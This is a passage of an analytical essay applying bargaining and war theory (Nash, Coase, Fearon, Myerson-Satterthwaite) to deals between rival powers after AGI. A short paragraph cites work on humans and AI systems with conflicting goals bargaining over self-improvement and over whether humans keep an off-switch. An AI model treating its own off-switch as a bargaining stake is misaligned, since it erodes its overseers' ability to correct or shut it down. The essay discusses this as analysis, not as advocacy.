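*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from a different set of four conditions and reaches a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. Here both rules give 4.8 systems. If B could give up no more than 5 systems, Nash's rule would still give 4.8, since the parties would not have chosen more than 5 anyway. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A would get only about 4.6, because the most A could hope to gain would fall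 from 1.6 to 1.

Other arguments support Nash's rule, however. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that replacing the first condition with a requirement that the parties benefit from the agreement gives the same result. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) also derives a solution by modelling the negotiation itself as a game.

### Who pays for restraint

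Now suppose an existing arrangement prevents A from acting without B's consent. The disagreement point is then zero for both. A would offer at most 4 systems for permission, and B would want at least 5.6, so they make no deal.

| | A is free to act | A needs B's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deal | A acts | A holds back |
| Possible deals | B pays A between 4 and 5.6 | None |
| With bargaining | A holds back | A holds back |
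| Final result for A | +4.8 | 0 |
| Final result for B | −4.8 | 0 |

A holds back in both cases, and the starting right determines only who pays. The economist Ronald Coase made this point in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the example of a rancher whose third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If he doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. In both cases he keeps the steer only if it brings in more than $3. Coase assumes that bargaining costs nothing.

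He also objects to treating one side as the source of the harm. A confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, but silencing the machinery would harm the confectioner. Likewise, A's initiative would harm B, and banning it would harm A. The bargain doesn't settle which of them should bear the loss, and 4.8 systems depend on the answer. Supporters of a long reflection therefore have a strong interest in establishing, before bargaining starts, that irreversible steps need consent.

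The payment of 4.8 equals A's value offset. V, the average of the two powers' expected values, was −0.8, and their offsets were +4.8 and −4.8. When two powers split the surplus from restraint equally, the payment always equals the eager power's offset, and the surplus is twice the size of V. Restraint is worth buying only when V is negative.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. In an earlier example, one power stood to gain 2 from the initiative and four others to lose 1 each. An equal split of the surplus gives the eager power 2.4 systems, 0.6 from each of the others, and leaves all five powers 0.4 better off than if the eager power acted. But larger groups are harder to hold together. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, warns that some members may do better by leaving and making a deal among themselves. He also notes that game theorists have proposed at least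 three ways to divide the gains in large groups when members can't simply transfer value, and these can produce different divisions.

Nash limited his analysis in *The Bargaining Problem* to cases where neither party can affect the other's wellbeing without its consent. A can affect the other power without its consent, and the calculation works only if both powers know what A would do without a deal. A has a reason to seem more eager to act than it is. Coase noticed that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to make the farmer pay more to reduce it, but thought this would affect only the payment, not the final size of the herd. That is less reassuring when a power seeks a better deal by preparing for a step that nobody could reverse.

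### When value cannot change hands

So far, the powers have had something to exchange that both want and that keeps its value when it changes hands. Nash points out that a common medium such as money makes the bargaining solution especially simple, because both parties then make the same profit. He adds that this works only if each party's utility rises roughly in proportion to money over the relevant range.

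Suppose A and B have nothing to exchange. They can agree that A acts, that A holds back, or that a lottery decides. If A is free to act, it does, because every alternative makes it worse off. If A needs B's consent, B refuses. In this case, the initial assignment of rights determines whether the initiative goes ahead, as well as who gains.

A deal can still work if systems lose some of their value when transferred. If B's systems are less useful to A, perhaps because they are far from A's own, B has to hand over more of them. B will give up at most 5.6 systems and A needs the equivalent of 4, so the deal works only if each system keeps at least 71% of its value. A deal can also fail because B owns too little. If B owned only 3 systems, it could not offer enough to secure A's restraint, although it would still refuse 4 systems in exchange for its consent.

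Some powers may refuse material offers on principle. Tomasik cites research which found that people become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money, but more willing when the other side concedes something it holds sacred. A power that believes nobody has the right to decide the future for everyone else might be insulted by an offer of star systems but still accept its rival's promise never to create minds designed to suffer.

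### Forms a bargain can take

A side payment can be spread over time. Suppose both powers discount the future at 1% a year, and B pays A 0.048 systems' worth of resources every year for as long as A holds back. At any point, the remaining payments are worth 4.8 to each power. A would lose them if it acted to gain 4, and B would lose 5.6 if it stopped paying to save 4.8. Both therefore have a reason to continue, as long as the initiative's value to A stays below 4.8 and B can keep paying.

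The powers could also divide regions or resources. Tomasik suggests that distant galaxies would be easiest to divide before anyone launches probes to claim them. Each power could receive its own part of the universe, or every probe could carry the same agreed mixture of aims, so that nobody would gain by launching more than its share. The agreement would have to bind systems that go on learning for billions of years, and Tomasik doubts that anyone could keep those systems' goals fixed for so long.

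Powers with no common currency can link several issues in one package. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money but own some small objects. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and receives things worth 20, while Jack gives up 4 and receives 9. The whip and the bat are each worth 2 to both men, but Bill includes them to make the package attractive enough for Jack.

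Under one proposed deal, known as "chips for safety", the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for China's cooperation on safety. Linking these issues was already difficult in 2024, when the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the controls lifted, and the talks made no meaningful progress. Each side had something the other wanted, but they had not agreed to discuss both subjects together.

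Lotteries help when the parties could gain from working together but each prefers a different project. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two people who could each spend an afternoon on their own project or work together on one of them. Each values working alone at 5, getting help at 10 and helping the other at 4. Neither will agree to help, but tossing a coin to choose the project has an expected value of 7 for each. If they faced this choice every week, they could take turns. Ord finds that where both are possible, lotteries usually do less well than side payments, such as a donation from the person whose project wins to the other's favourite charity.

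The powers might also agree only to wait and negotiate again later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that this may have made the treaty possible. A post-AGI deal could cover only the resources the powers expect to use within twenty years. But a power that has grown stronger by then will demand better terms, and each power has a reason to race for a stronger position as the date approaches.

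Renegotiation also becomes slow once the parties have spread out. Tomasik estimates that delegates from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across, would need 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and their decisions would take another 55 million years to travel back.

### Moral trade

Powers with different values may be able to do more than compensate one another, because one can often give the other a great deal while giving up little that it values itself. Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria, a vegetarian, wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the change alone, and both think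 the trade makes the world better.

People with opposed aims can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. They can still make the deal if they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as effectively as the other's. Each then expects the two donations together to help their own side as much as a single $500 donation to their campaign would. Each should still prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their campaign.

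Such trades are rare, except when legislators trade votes. Before the 2012 American election, the website Repledge.com planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of the laws on political donations. Ord thinks lack of trust is the main obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. A power that compensates a rival for holding back likewise has to trust that the rival wouldn't have held back anyway.

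Tomasik applies the idea to a race for AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it, even if that means losing most habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and imposing its values. If victory is worth 100 and defeat nothing, each expects 50 from the race. They could instead agree to remove most of the suffering animals, starting with those that matter least to the ecologists, and to preserve some of every species. Tomasik guesses that this compromise might be worth about 60 to each side.

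The terms of a compromise depend on each side's power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point would be 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. Under Tomasik's assumptions about the possible compromises, Nash's rule would then give the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both sides would still gain, but the welfarists would get far less than before, although their cause is no worse. Tomasik regrets this and sees no way around it. People with no chance of winning have no bargaining power, and Nash's rule protects them only if one of the parties cares about them.

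The gains from trade between groups with different values could be enormous after AGI. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups that prefer different kinds of star system could also trade them. Some groups might use the same resources for both their aims, as when people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom together create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

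These gains shrink or disappear when both parties value resources linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good, and want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. Tomasik's example is a contest between a maker of paperclips and a maker of staples. If the first has a two-thirds chance of winning everything, it is indifferent between taking that chance and receiving two thirds of the resources for certain. Suppose two powers are competing for 100 star systems with equal chances:

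| Value of n systems | Half for certain | Even chance of everything | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 7.1 | 5 | Half for certain |
| n | 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| n² | 2,500 | 5,000 | The gamble |

Tomasik thinks that few powers value resources more the more they already have. But linear values may be common after AGI, because very rich powers might spend most of their wealth on wants with no natural limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that similar values can make trade harder. Two groups who both care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

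Even linear powers have some room to bargain. A power that wants to make paperclips needs planets with iron, while one that wants to run vast simulations needs stars for energy, so they could trade planets for stars. Fighting also uses up resources. In the earlier race for star systems, if both powers were equally likely to win, both would gain by agreeing not to race, even if they valued every system equally.

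### Deals before the winner is known

Powers that dislike risk have a further reason to bargain while they are still uncertain who would win. Forethought considers a deal between the United States and China while both agree that each has a 50% chance of achieving a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to seize nearly all future resources. Each now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1, whereas a deal could give them 5,000 each.

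Forethought assumes that both sides value resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same amount. With base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each side should therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100, and the deal offers fifty times that. Giving each side 100 units would use only 200 of the 10,000, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide.

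The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus in units | 9,800 | 6,016 | 3,688 | 879 |

An even split remains acceptable to both sides as long as the chance of an American victory is between about 8% and 92%, but they might still agree on a different one. With a 90% chance of winning, the stronger side would take 5,000 units if it had no better offer, since it values its gamble at only about 4,000. Under Nash's rule, it would get about 8,850. With a 99% chance, it would insist on at least 91% of everything.

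Forethought also shows that the surplus can be expected to fall over time, whatever the odds are now. If both sides are rational, they can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because their current estimates would already reflect that. Suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the surplus about 8,400, and news will soon move that chance to either 99% or 61% with equal probability. The surplus will become either 879 or about 9,700, which averages about 5,300, because the possible fall is larger than the possible rise. The weaker side has more reason to settle early. The stronger side may prefer to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

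Unlike the race between two overconfident powers, this bargain doesn't depend on a disagreement about the odds. Both sides would want it at a shared probability of 50%, so it also passes the no-betting test. It does depend heavily on their attitudes to risk, as one can see by keeping Forethought's figures and changing how the powers value resources:

| Value of n units | Guaranteed amount as good as the gamble at even odds | Surplus at even odds | Odds at which both accept an even split |
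|---|---|---|---|
| log n | 100 | 9,800 | 8% to 92% |
| √n | 2,550 | 4,900 | 30% to 70% |
| n | 5,000 | None | None |

The case for hurrying is therefore much weaker if the powers value distant galaxies linearly than if they mainly want to survive and prosper, which takes only a tiny fraction of the available resources. Governments today probably care more about survival than about how many galaxies they might own, but if the argument about wealth is right, this could change as they grow richer.

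### Binding choices before reflection

An early deal about the whole future is the kind of irreversible step that a long reflection is meant to postpone, a worry Forethought takes seriously. People who sign early may later see that they reasoned poorly even given what they knew at the time, not just that they were unlucky. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about stock markets, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

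Forethought suggests that the parties could limit the fraction of future resources that an early deal covers, or agree that a wiser AI system may later cancel it if it was clearly misconceived. It also suggests that they could settle only who owns what, and leave open how the owners will use it. In a comment on the forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt goes further and proposes that the parties fix only the general principles of exchange and trust wiser successors to work out fair terms. That would reduce the risk of a foolish contract, but a promise of fairness would give a power less protection than a promise of 5,000 units, especially if its rival had won by the time anyone interpreted the promise.

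Making deals early and taking time to reflect conflict less than they seem to. Early deals benefit the parties because no one yet knows who will win, while reflection is mostly about what is worth doing with the winnings. Powers could agree on their shares early and then spend centuries deciding how to use them.

An equal split at even odds is also fairly safe if a power is mistaken about its own values. Suppose a power signs because it dislikes risk, then discovers after long reflection that it values every galaxy equally. It has lost almost nothing, since 5,000 units for certain are worth practically the same to it as the gamble. But if it had accepted 200 units because it valued the gamble at only 100, it would discover that it had given up an expected 5,000. Lopsided deals are therefore better postponed, or signed only with a right to cancel.

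The powers could make the terms of a deal depend on the results of reflection. In one of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben each own 50 units of resources and agree that a certain moral theory has a 10% chance of proving correct. If it does, resources can do a hundred times as much good. Ben doesn't care which theory is correct, so he promises to give Ava all his units if this theory is correct, and she promises to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, and the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. With two equal parties, such a deal can at most roughly double what Ava achieves. They would also need a judge they both trust to decide which theory was correct, and Forethought thinks an AI system might become such a judge.

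### One system or two shares

The powers could build one AI system together instead of dividing the future. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. The new laboratory would develop one base model and adapt it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib argue that this would end the race without giving up the benefits of AI, because one country's use of a model doesn't stop the other from using a copy.

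Under their plan, the two countries would share the technology but keep their own aims. In a comment on the Forethought post, OscarD prefers a single superintelligent system that would manage all of humanity's resources and give both countries some influence over its goals. He worries that two separate powers could go to war, threaten each other or waste resources in a race to settle space. He also thinks one agent could find compromises between two sets of values more easily than two agents could. Forethought sees advantages in keeping two systems, because people could compare them and leave one for the other, whereas a single ruler could impose narrow values on everyone.

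In OscarD's preferred version, the two countries would agree on some basic moral principles, or just on a process of reflection, and then let the system decide. He expects this to create a larger surplus because each side believes that honest reflection would support its own ideology. But that extra surplus is a case of spurious unanimity, because the two sides can't both be right about where reflection will lead. They would have a better reason to sign if each accepted that reflection might reject its ideology and still preferred that risk to a race.

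The countries would still have to bargain over the system's weights, and the stronger one would have the same advantage. If their aims were linear and incompatible, the system could find few compromises, and its main benefit would be preventing a damaging conflict. It would also expose both countries to the same mistake if its designers got its goals wrong. In another comment on the post, Michael Dickens argues that if the two governments were willing to cooperate at all, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do so safely. This is also a bargain over restraint. An agreement on shares could make it easier to reach, because a power that is sure of its share has less to gain by racing.

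### What shared estimates settle

Good forecasts remain valuable to powers that bargain, because the size of the surplus depends on them. If A and B revised their shared estimate of the initiative's chance of success, their bargain would change as follows, with each surplus divided by Nash's rule:

| Chance of success | Value to A | Value to B | If A is free to act | If A needs B's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
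| 30% | −0.5 | −12.8 | A holds back unpaid | A holds back |
| 50% | +2.5 | −8 | B pays 5.25, A holds back | A holds back |
| 60% | +4 | −5.6 | B pays 4.8, A holds back | A holds back |
| 70% | +5.5 | −3.2 | A acts | A pays 4.35 and acts |
| 90% | +8.5 | +1.6 | A acts | A acts, B agrees |

The surplus from restraint is 5.5 at a 50% chance of success and 1.6 at 60%, and it disappears at about 64%. Above that, A gains more from acting than B loses, so the surplus comes from letting A act. An error of a few percentage points in the estimated chance of success could therefore lead B to compensate A for restraint when both would do better if A acted and B received some compensation.

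Powers with different estimates may miss a bargain that would benefit them both. Suppose A thinks its action has an 80% chance of success, while B thinks the chance is 60%. A expects to gain 7 by acting and will not accept less to hold back, but B will offer no more than 5.6. If they pooled their evidence and settled on 60%, they could agree on 4.8. B could use the kind of conversation Aumann describes to lower the amount A would accept, but A, knowing this, has a reason to sound optimistic.

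If both sides are overconfident about winning a race, sharing evidence about who would win can make a deal possible, as it did for the two powers that each thought their probes were faster. Once the sides agree on the odds, further evidence can be expected to reduce the surplus from a deal.

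## Why bargains between powers fail, and what might prevent it

Power A would gain the equivalent of 4 star systems from the initiative and power B would lose 5.6, so both would be better off if B gave A 4.8 systems not to pursue it. Real rivals often fail to make such deals, and political scientists have studied these failures mainly in the case of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen at all, since fighting is costly and some peaceful settlement should therefore leave both sides better off.

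In his example, two states dispute $100. War would cost each $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This bargaining range exists whenever fighting is costly and neither side enjoys gambling. A good chance of winning therefore doesn't explain a war, because the stronger side could use it to demand a better settlement.

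Unlike war, the initiative is wasteful only if B loses more than A gains. In that case, B could compensate A for holding back and still be better off, so the puzzle is why A would act. Fearon finds three reasons why rational states might fail to reach a bargain: they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they cannot commit to keeping the agreement, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

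### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose B's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 systems, and only B knows it. A offers to hold back in exchange for some number of systems. If A asks for 4.8, B will accept 52% of the time, and A will end up with 4.4 on average. If A asks for 7, B will accept only 30% of the time, but A's average rises to 4.9, the highest it can reach. So A asks for 7, and if B's loss is 5.6, B refuses and A acts. Fearon finds the same trade-off in a model of war. A state that demands more gets more if its rival gives way, and under broad conditions its best demand carries some risk of war.

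A could ask B how much it would lose, but B would understate the figure to concede less. States in a crisis have the opposite motive and exaggerate their willingness to fight. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted the warning because they had expected Russia to bluster whether or not it intended to fight.

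Sometimes a power cannot reveal the truth without losing its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and explaining the Japanese plan in full would have helped Russia to defeat it. A power with secret AI capabilities could face the same problem.

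Governments can make their statements more believable by doing something costly that a less determined government would avoid, such as mobilising troops. But the most convincing actions are often those that make war more likely. A power could show its eagerness for the initiative by building the probes and preparing them for launch, but this would also make a hasty or mistaken launch more likely. B might refuse even a price it could afford, so that other powers don't learn that it will pay. Fearon notes that states have sometimes fought costly wars to avoid a reputation for making concessions.

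### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A better negotiating procedure could prevent some of these failures, but not all of them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider one seller with a single object and one buyer who may want it. They assume that:

- each side knows what the object is worth to it, but not what it is worth to the other;
- the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a known range, and the ranges overlap;
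- both sides are neutral towards risk and value money at a constant rate;
- either side can refuse to take part if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose;
- no outsider contributes money.

They prove that no procedure can then ensure that the object is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem covers haggling, sealed offers and every other set of rules. An honest broker could ask both sides for their values, work out how they would have behaved under any given rules, and impose the same result, so the proof only needs to show that no such broker can succeed.

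Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's half the time, by an average of 1/3. But Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under any rules, the average gap among the trades that take place must be at least 1/2. Raising the average to that level requires giving up trades with small gaps. Under the best rule, the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This happens in 9/32 of cases, or 28%. Averaged over all cases, the gain is 9/64, which is 84% of the 1/6 that the two sides could gain with full information.

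A simple auction can achieve this. Both sides write down a price in secret, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 1/4 plus two thirds of its value, and the buyer offers 1/12 plus two thirds of its value. Each side shades its price to get better terms, so they miss the trades with the smallest gains.

Now let A be the seller of restraint and B the buyer. A's value is what it would gain from the initiative, and B's is what it would lose. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 systems, a deal requires B's loss to exceed A's gain by at least 2.5. In the original example, the difference is only 1.6. A would ask for about 5.2 systems and B would offer about 4.6, so A would go ahead with the initiative.

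| If A is free to act | Chance that B pays A to hold back | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the stakes | 50% | 100% |
| Best rule when the stakes are private | 28% | 84% |
| A names a final price | 25% | 75% |

Losing 16% of the gains would be tolerable in a series of small trades. But even under the best rule, A goes ahead in 44% of the cases in which both sides would have gained from a deal for restraint, and A cannot undo the initiative afterwards.

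If A needs B's consent, the roles reverse and B sells permission. The initiative then goes ahead only when A's gain exceeds B's loss by 2.5, which again happens 28% of the time, compared with 72% when A is free to act. With full information, the figure would be 50% in both cases, and the starting right would determine only who pays, as Coase argued. When the stakes are private, the starting right also affects how often the initiative goes ahead. If A is free to act, the initiative goes ahead too often, as in the unilateralist's curse, even though neither power has misjudged it.

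The theorem's premises suggest some ways to prevent failure. If everyone knows that A would gain at least 5 and B would lose at most 4, the ranges don't overlap, and both would always accept a fixed price of 4.5. The theorem fits better once the powers have pooled their evidence about V, because only their offsets are then private, and these may well be independent.

An outsider could also subsidize honest reporting. The broker could charge B the amount A reports and pay A the amount B reports, so that neither could improve its own price by lying. But the broker would pay out more than it took in. With values from 0 to 10, the average shortfall is about 1.7 systems, as much as the deals are worth to the two powers. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient procedure can work with a smaller subsidy. Other powers that fear the initiative might contribute, though each would prefer the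 others to pay.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that money has a constant value and shows that efficient trade is possible if the parties' utility functions don't depend too strongly on their private information. It also cites results showing that trade approaches efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Those results are of little help to a handful of powers, each of which can take the initiative alone.

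### Promises that a power would break

Bargains can fail even when the powers have no secrets, because no higher authority makes them keep their word. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again does not deter either of them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

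Suppose A and B share 100 star systems. Whoever launches its probes first has an 80% chance of taking them all, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 systems in the resulting conflict. Launching first is worth 70 systems on average, so each power will wait only if it gets at least 70, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large. Even in 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not reason this way. He thinks such advantages more often make other problems worse by shrinking the bargaining range. Probes that permanently claim whatever they reach first could be a purer example than armies of a first-strike advantage that rules out any bargain.

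A change in the balance of power can also prevent a deal. Suppose war would destroy 20 of the 100 systems, and B has a 60% chance of winning now but will have only 30% next year. Fighting now is worth 48 to B. Next year, A could expect 56 from a war and would insist on at least that much, leaving B with at most 44 from then on. Both would do better than by fighting now if A promised B 50 systems for good and kept the promise, but A would have no reason to keep it once it was stronger. B therefore attacks now if it cares mainly about the long run.

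*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) derives the general condition under which bargaining fails: power shifts in one period by more than the surplus from peace. If both sides are very patient and war would destroy a fraction d of what is at stake, they fight when one side's chance of victory is about to shift by more than d/(1 − d).

| Share that war would destroy | 5% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
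|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the chance of victory that leads to war | over 5 points | over 25 points | over 50 points | none |

In Fearon's model, a declining state fights even though both sides agree about their relative strength. The peace terms it would have to accept once it was weaker are reason enough, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. A power that expected to fall behind might likewise attack while it still could, although it would have preferred a lasting agreement.

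The rising power can sometimes prevent this by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensating rivals for territorial gains as an example of this. A power about to pull ahead in AI might share its technology for the same reason.

Some concessions change the balance of power. Israel and its neighbours could not easily compromise over the Golan Heights, because whoever held the high ground would be stronger in the next dispute. If the 4.8 systems B gives A make A stronger, A can come back later and ask for more. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, finds the same difficulty in negotiations between humans and AI systems with conflicting goals. The two sides might bargain over whether the AI systems may improve themselves, or whether humans keep an off-switch. Any compromise on either question would make one side stronger.

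During a long period of restraint, the powers must also spend resources on guarding it. Suppose two powers share 100 systems equally, and each permanently devotes 15 of its 50 to deterring the other, which leaves it 35 to enjoy. If a war would destroy 20 systems and remove the need for defence, and each power had an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each could expect 40 on average from fighting. They would do better still by disarming and keeping 50 each, if they could trust each other. Powell treats the burden of deterrence as a separate route to war. It is a particular concern for a long reflection, since the powers might have to maintain deterrence for centuries.

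### Stakes that cannot be divided

Powers that disagree about whether to send probes might still be able to compromise, even though either someone launches them or nobody does. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could explain a war but doubts that they often do. States can usually add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

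Powell argues that the problem of indivisible stakes is really a commitment problem. Suppose two powers want a galaxy worth 100 that they cannot divide. If a war with even odds would destroy a fifth of the galaxy's value, each power can expect 40 from fighting and 50 from a coin toss, so both should prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 40 from a war, so it has a reason to fight. The toss works only if something forces the loser to accept the result.

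### Threats

A power may also demand resources by threatening to do something it would not otherwise want to do. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether Bob complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

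A party can gain from such threats because the terms of a bargain depend on what each side would get without a deal. Suppose A can commit to adding something to the initiative if B refuses to pay, and the addition would leave A worse off by 1 and B by 10. Without a deal, A now gets +3 and B gets −15.6. Under Nash's rule, B's payment rises from 4.8 to 9.3. The increase is half the difference between the extra harm to B and the extra harm to A, so a party has an incentive to look for actions that its rival hates and that do little harm to itself.

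If B always gave in, A would never have to carry out a threat. But B may suspect a bluff, or refuse in order to discourage further threats, and A may then carry out the threat to protect its own reputation. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a few carried-out threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. If suffering counts ten times as much as an equal amount of happiness, and powers used 5% of all resources to carry out threats, the harm would cancel more than half of the good done with the other 95%. If suffering and happiness counted equally, it would cancel only about a twentieth.

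People with the best values may also be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem closely. Little has been published on it, partly because spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

B could try to pay only powers that really want what they offer to give up. An A that gains 4 from the initiative would pursue it even if B did not mind, while an extortionist would not. But only A knows what it would gain, and an extortionist would claim to want whatever it threatened to do.

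### The race to commit first

If A can make a truly final offer, B should accept anything even slightly better than fighting. In the $100 example, A could take almost $70 and leave B just over $30. B could do the same to A if it committed first, so each wants to be first. If both bind themselves to demanding $69, they go to war and can expect only $30 each.

This is called a commitment race. A power that learns of its rival's commitment does best to give way, so it may prefer to commit before finding out what its rival has done. Haste and ignorance can then be advantages, whereas a long reflection needs time and knowledge. AI systems might also make commitments much faster than governments could understand them.

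Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed a partial remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, for parties that bargain through representatives such as AI systems. The powers agree beforehand to replace bad outcomes with milder ones, without having to predict how their systems will bargain. For example, both could instruct their systems to negotiate as before, but to toss a coin for the $100 whenever they would otherwise have gone to war. Negotiations that would have ended peacefully still end the same way. Failed ones are now worth $50 to each side on average instead of $30, so neither side is worse off on average, however often the systems fail to agree.

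The guarantee holds only if the systems negotiate as they would without the coin toss. A coin toss is less frightening than a war, so a system that took this into account might make bolder demands. Each system has to treat the toss as if it were as bad as war, and the other side has to be able to check that it does. The powers may also have to bargain over which milder outcome to use, since each would like better odds in the toss.

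A related proposal by Tobias Baumann, surrogate goals, addresses threats. B would give its AI system a strong aversion to some harmless event, such as the deletion of a meaningless file, so that an extortionist would threaten that event instead of something B cares about. Carrying out the threat would then do no real harm. But B's system might still make concessions to prevent the event, so extortion could remain worthwhile.

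### People without a seat at the table

A bargain can suit every power and still be terrible for everyone else. If the initiative would benefit A and B by 3 each and harm people without power by 100, A and B would both favour it and have nothing to negotiate about. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct moral view. Giving everyone a vote would not fully solve this, since a majority could ban things that matter enormously to a minority but hardly at all to the majority.

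The powers may also be divided internally. Fearon treats each state as a single actor, but he considers it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. A leader who expected to control the new galaxies personally might take the initiative even if it was bad for the country. B's payment would then have to satisfy the leader, and the country might receive little of it.

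### Could AI enforce the bargains?

Within a country, strangers can make contracts because courts will enforce them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that advanced AI could make agreements between great powers enforceable too. The United States and China could jointly build an impartial military, controlled by AI systems that are bound to enforce their treaty. In the past, an enforcer strong enough to hold great powers to a treaty would have been too tempting to capture. Jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

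Each power could also bind itself by putting AI systems in charge of some of its own assets, with instructions to damage those assets if it broke the agreement. If A would gain 4 from the initiative but then lose 5 in damaged assets, it would no longer want to act. Or each power could let AI systems retaliate against the other's violations, in proportion to their size, even when its leaders would rather not.

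In a more conventional arrangement, the powers would grow at the same pace, so that neither could gain a decisive lead through a single violation and each could punish small ones. Cold War arms treaties relied on similar mutual checks by satellite and on-site inspection. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences, so that both sides remained vulnerable and had less to gain by cheating. The powers could also merge some institutions, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency.

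If these methods worked, they would solve the commitment problems. A declining power could trust its rival's promise of 50 systems, and the loser of a coin toss would have to accept the result. Private stakes would still be a problem, because the Myerson and Satterthwaite theorem holds even with an honest broker whose decisions both sides obey.

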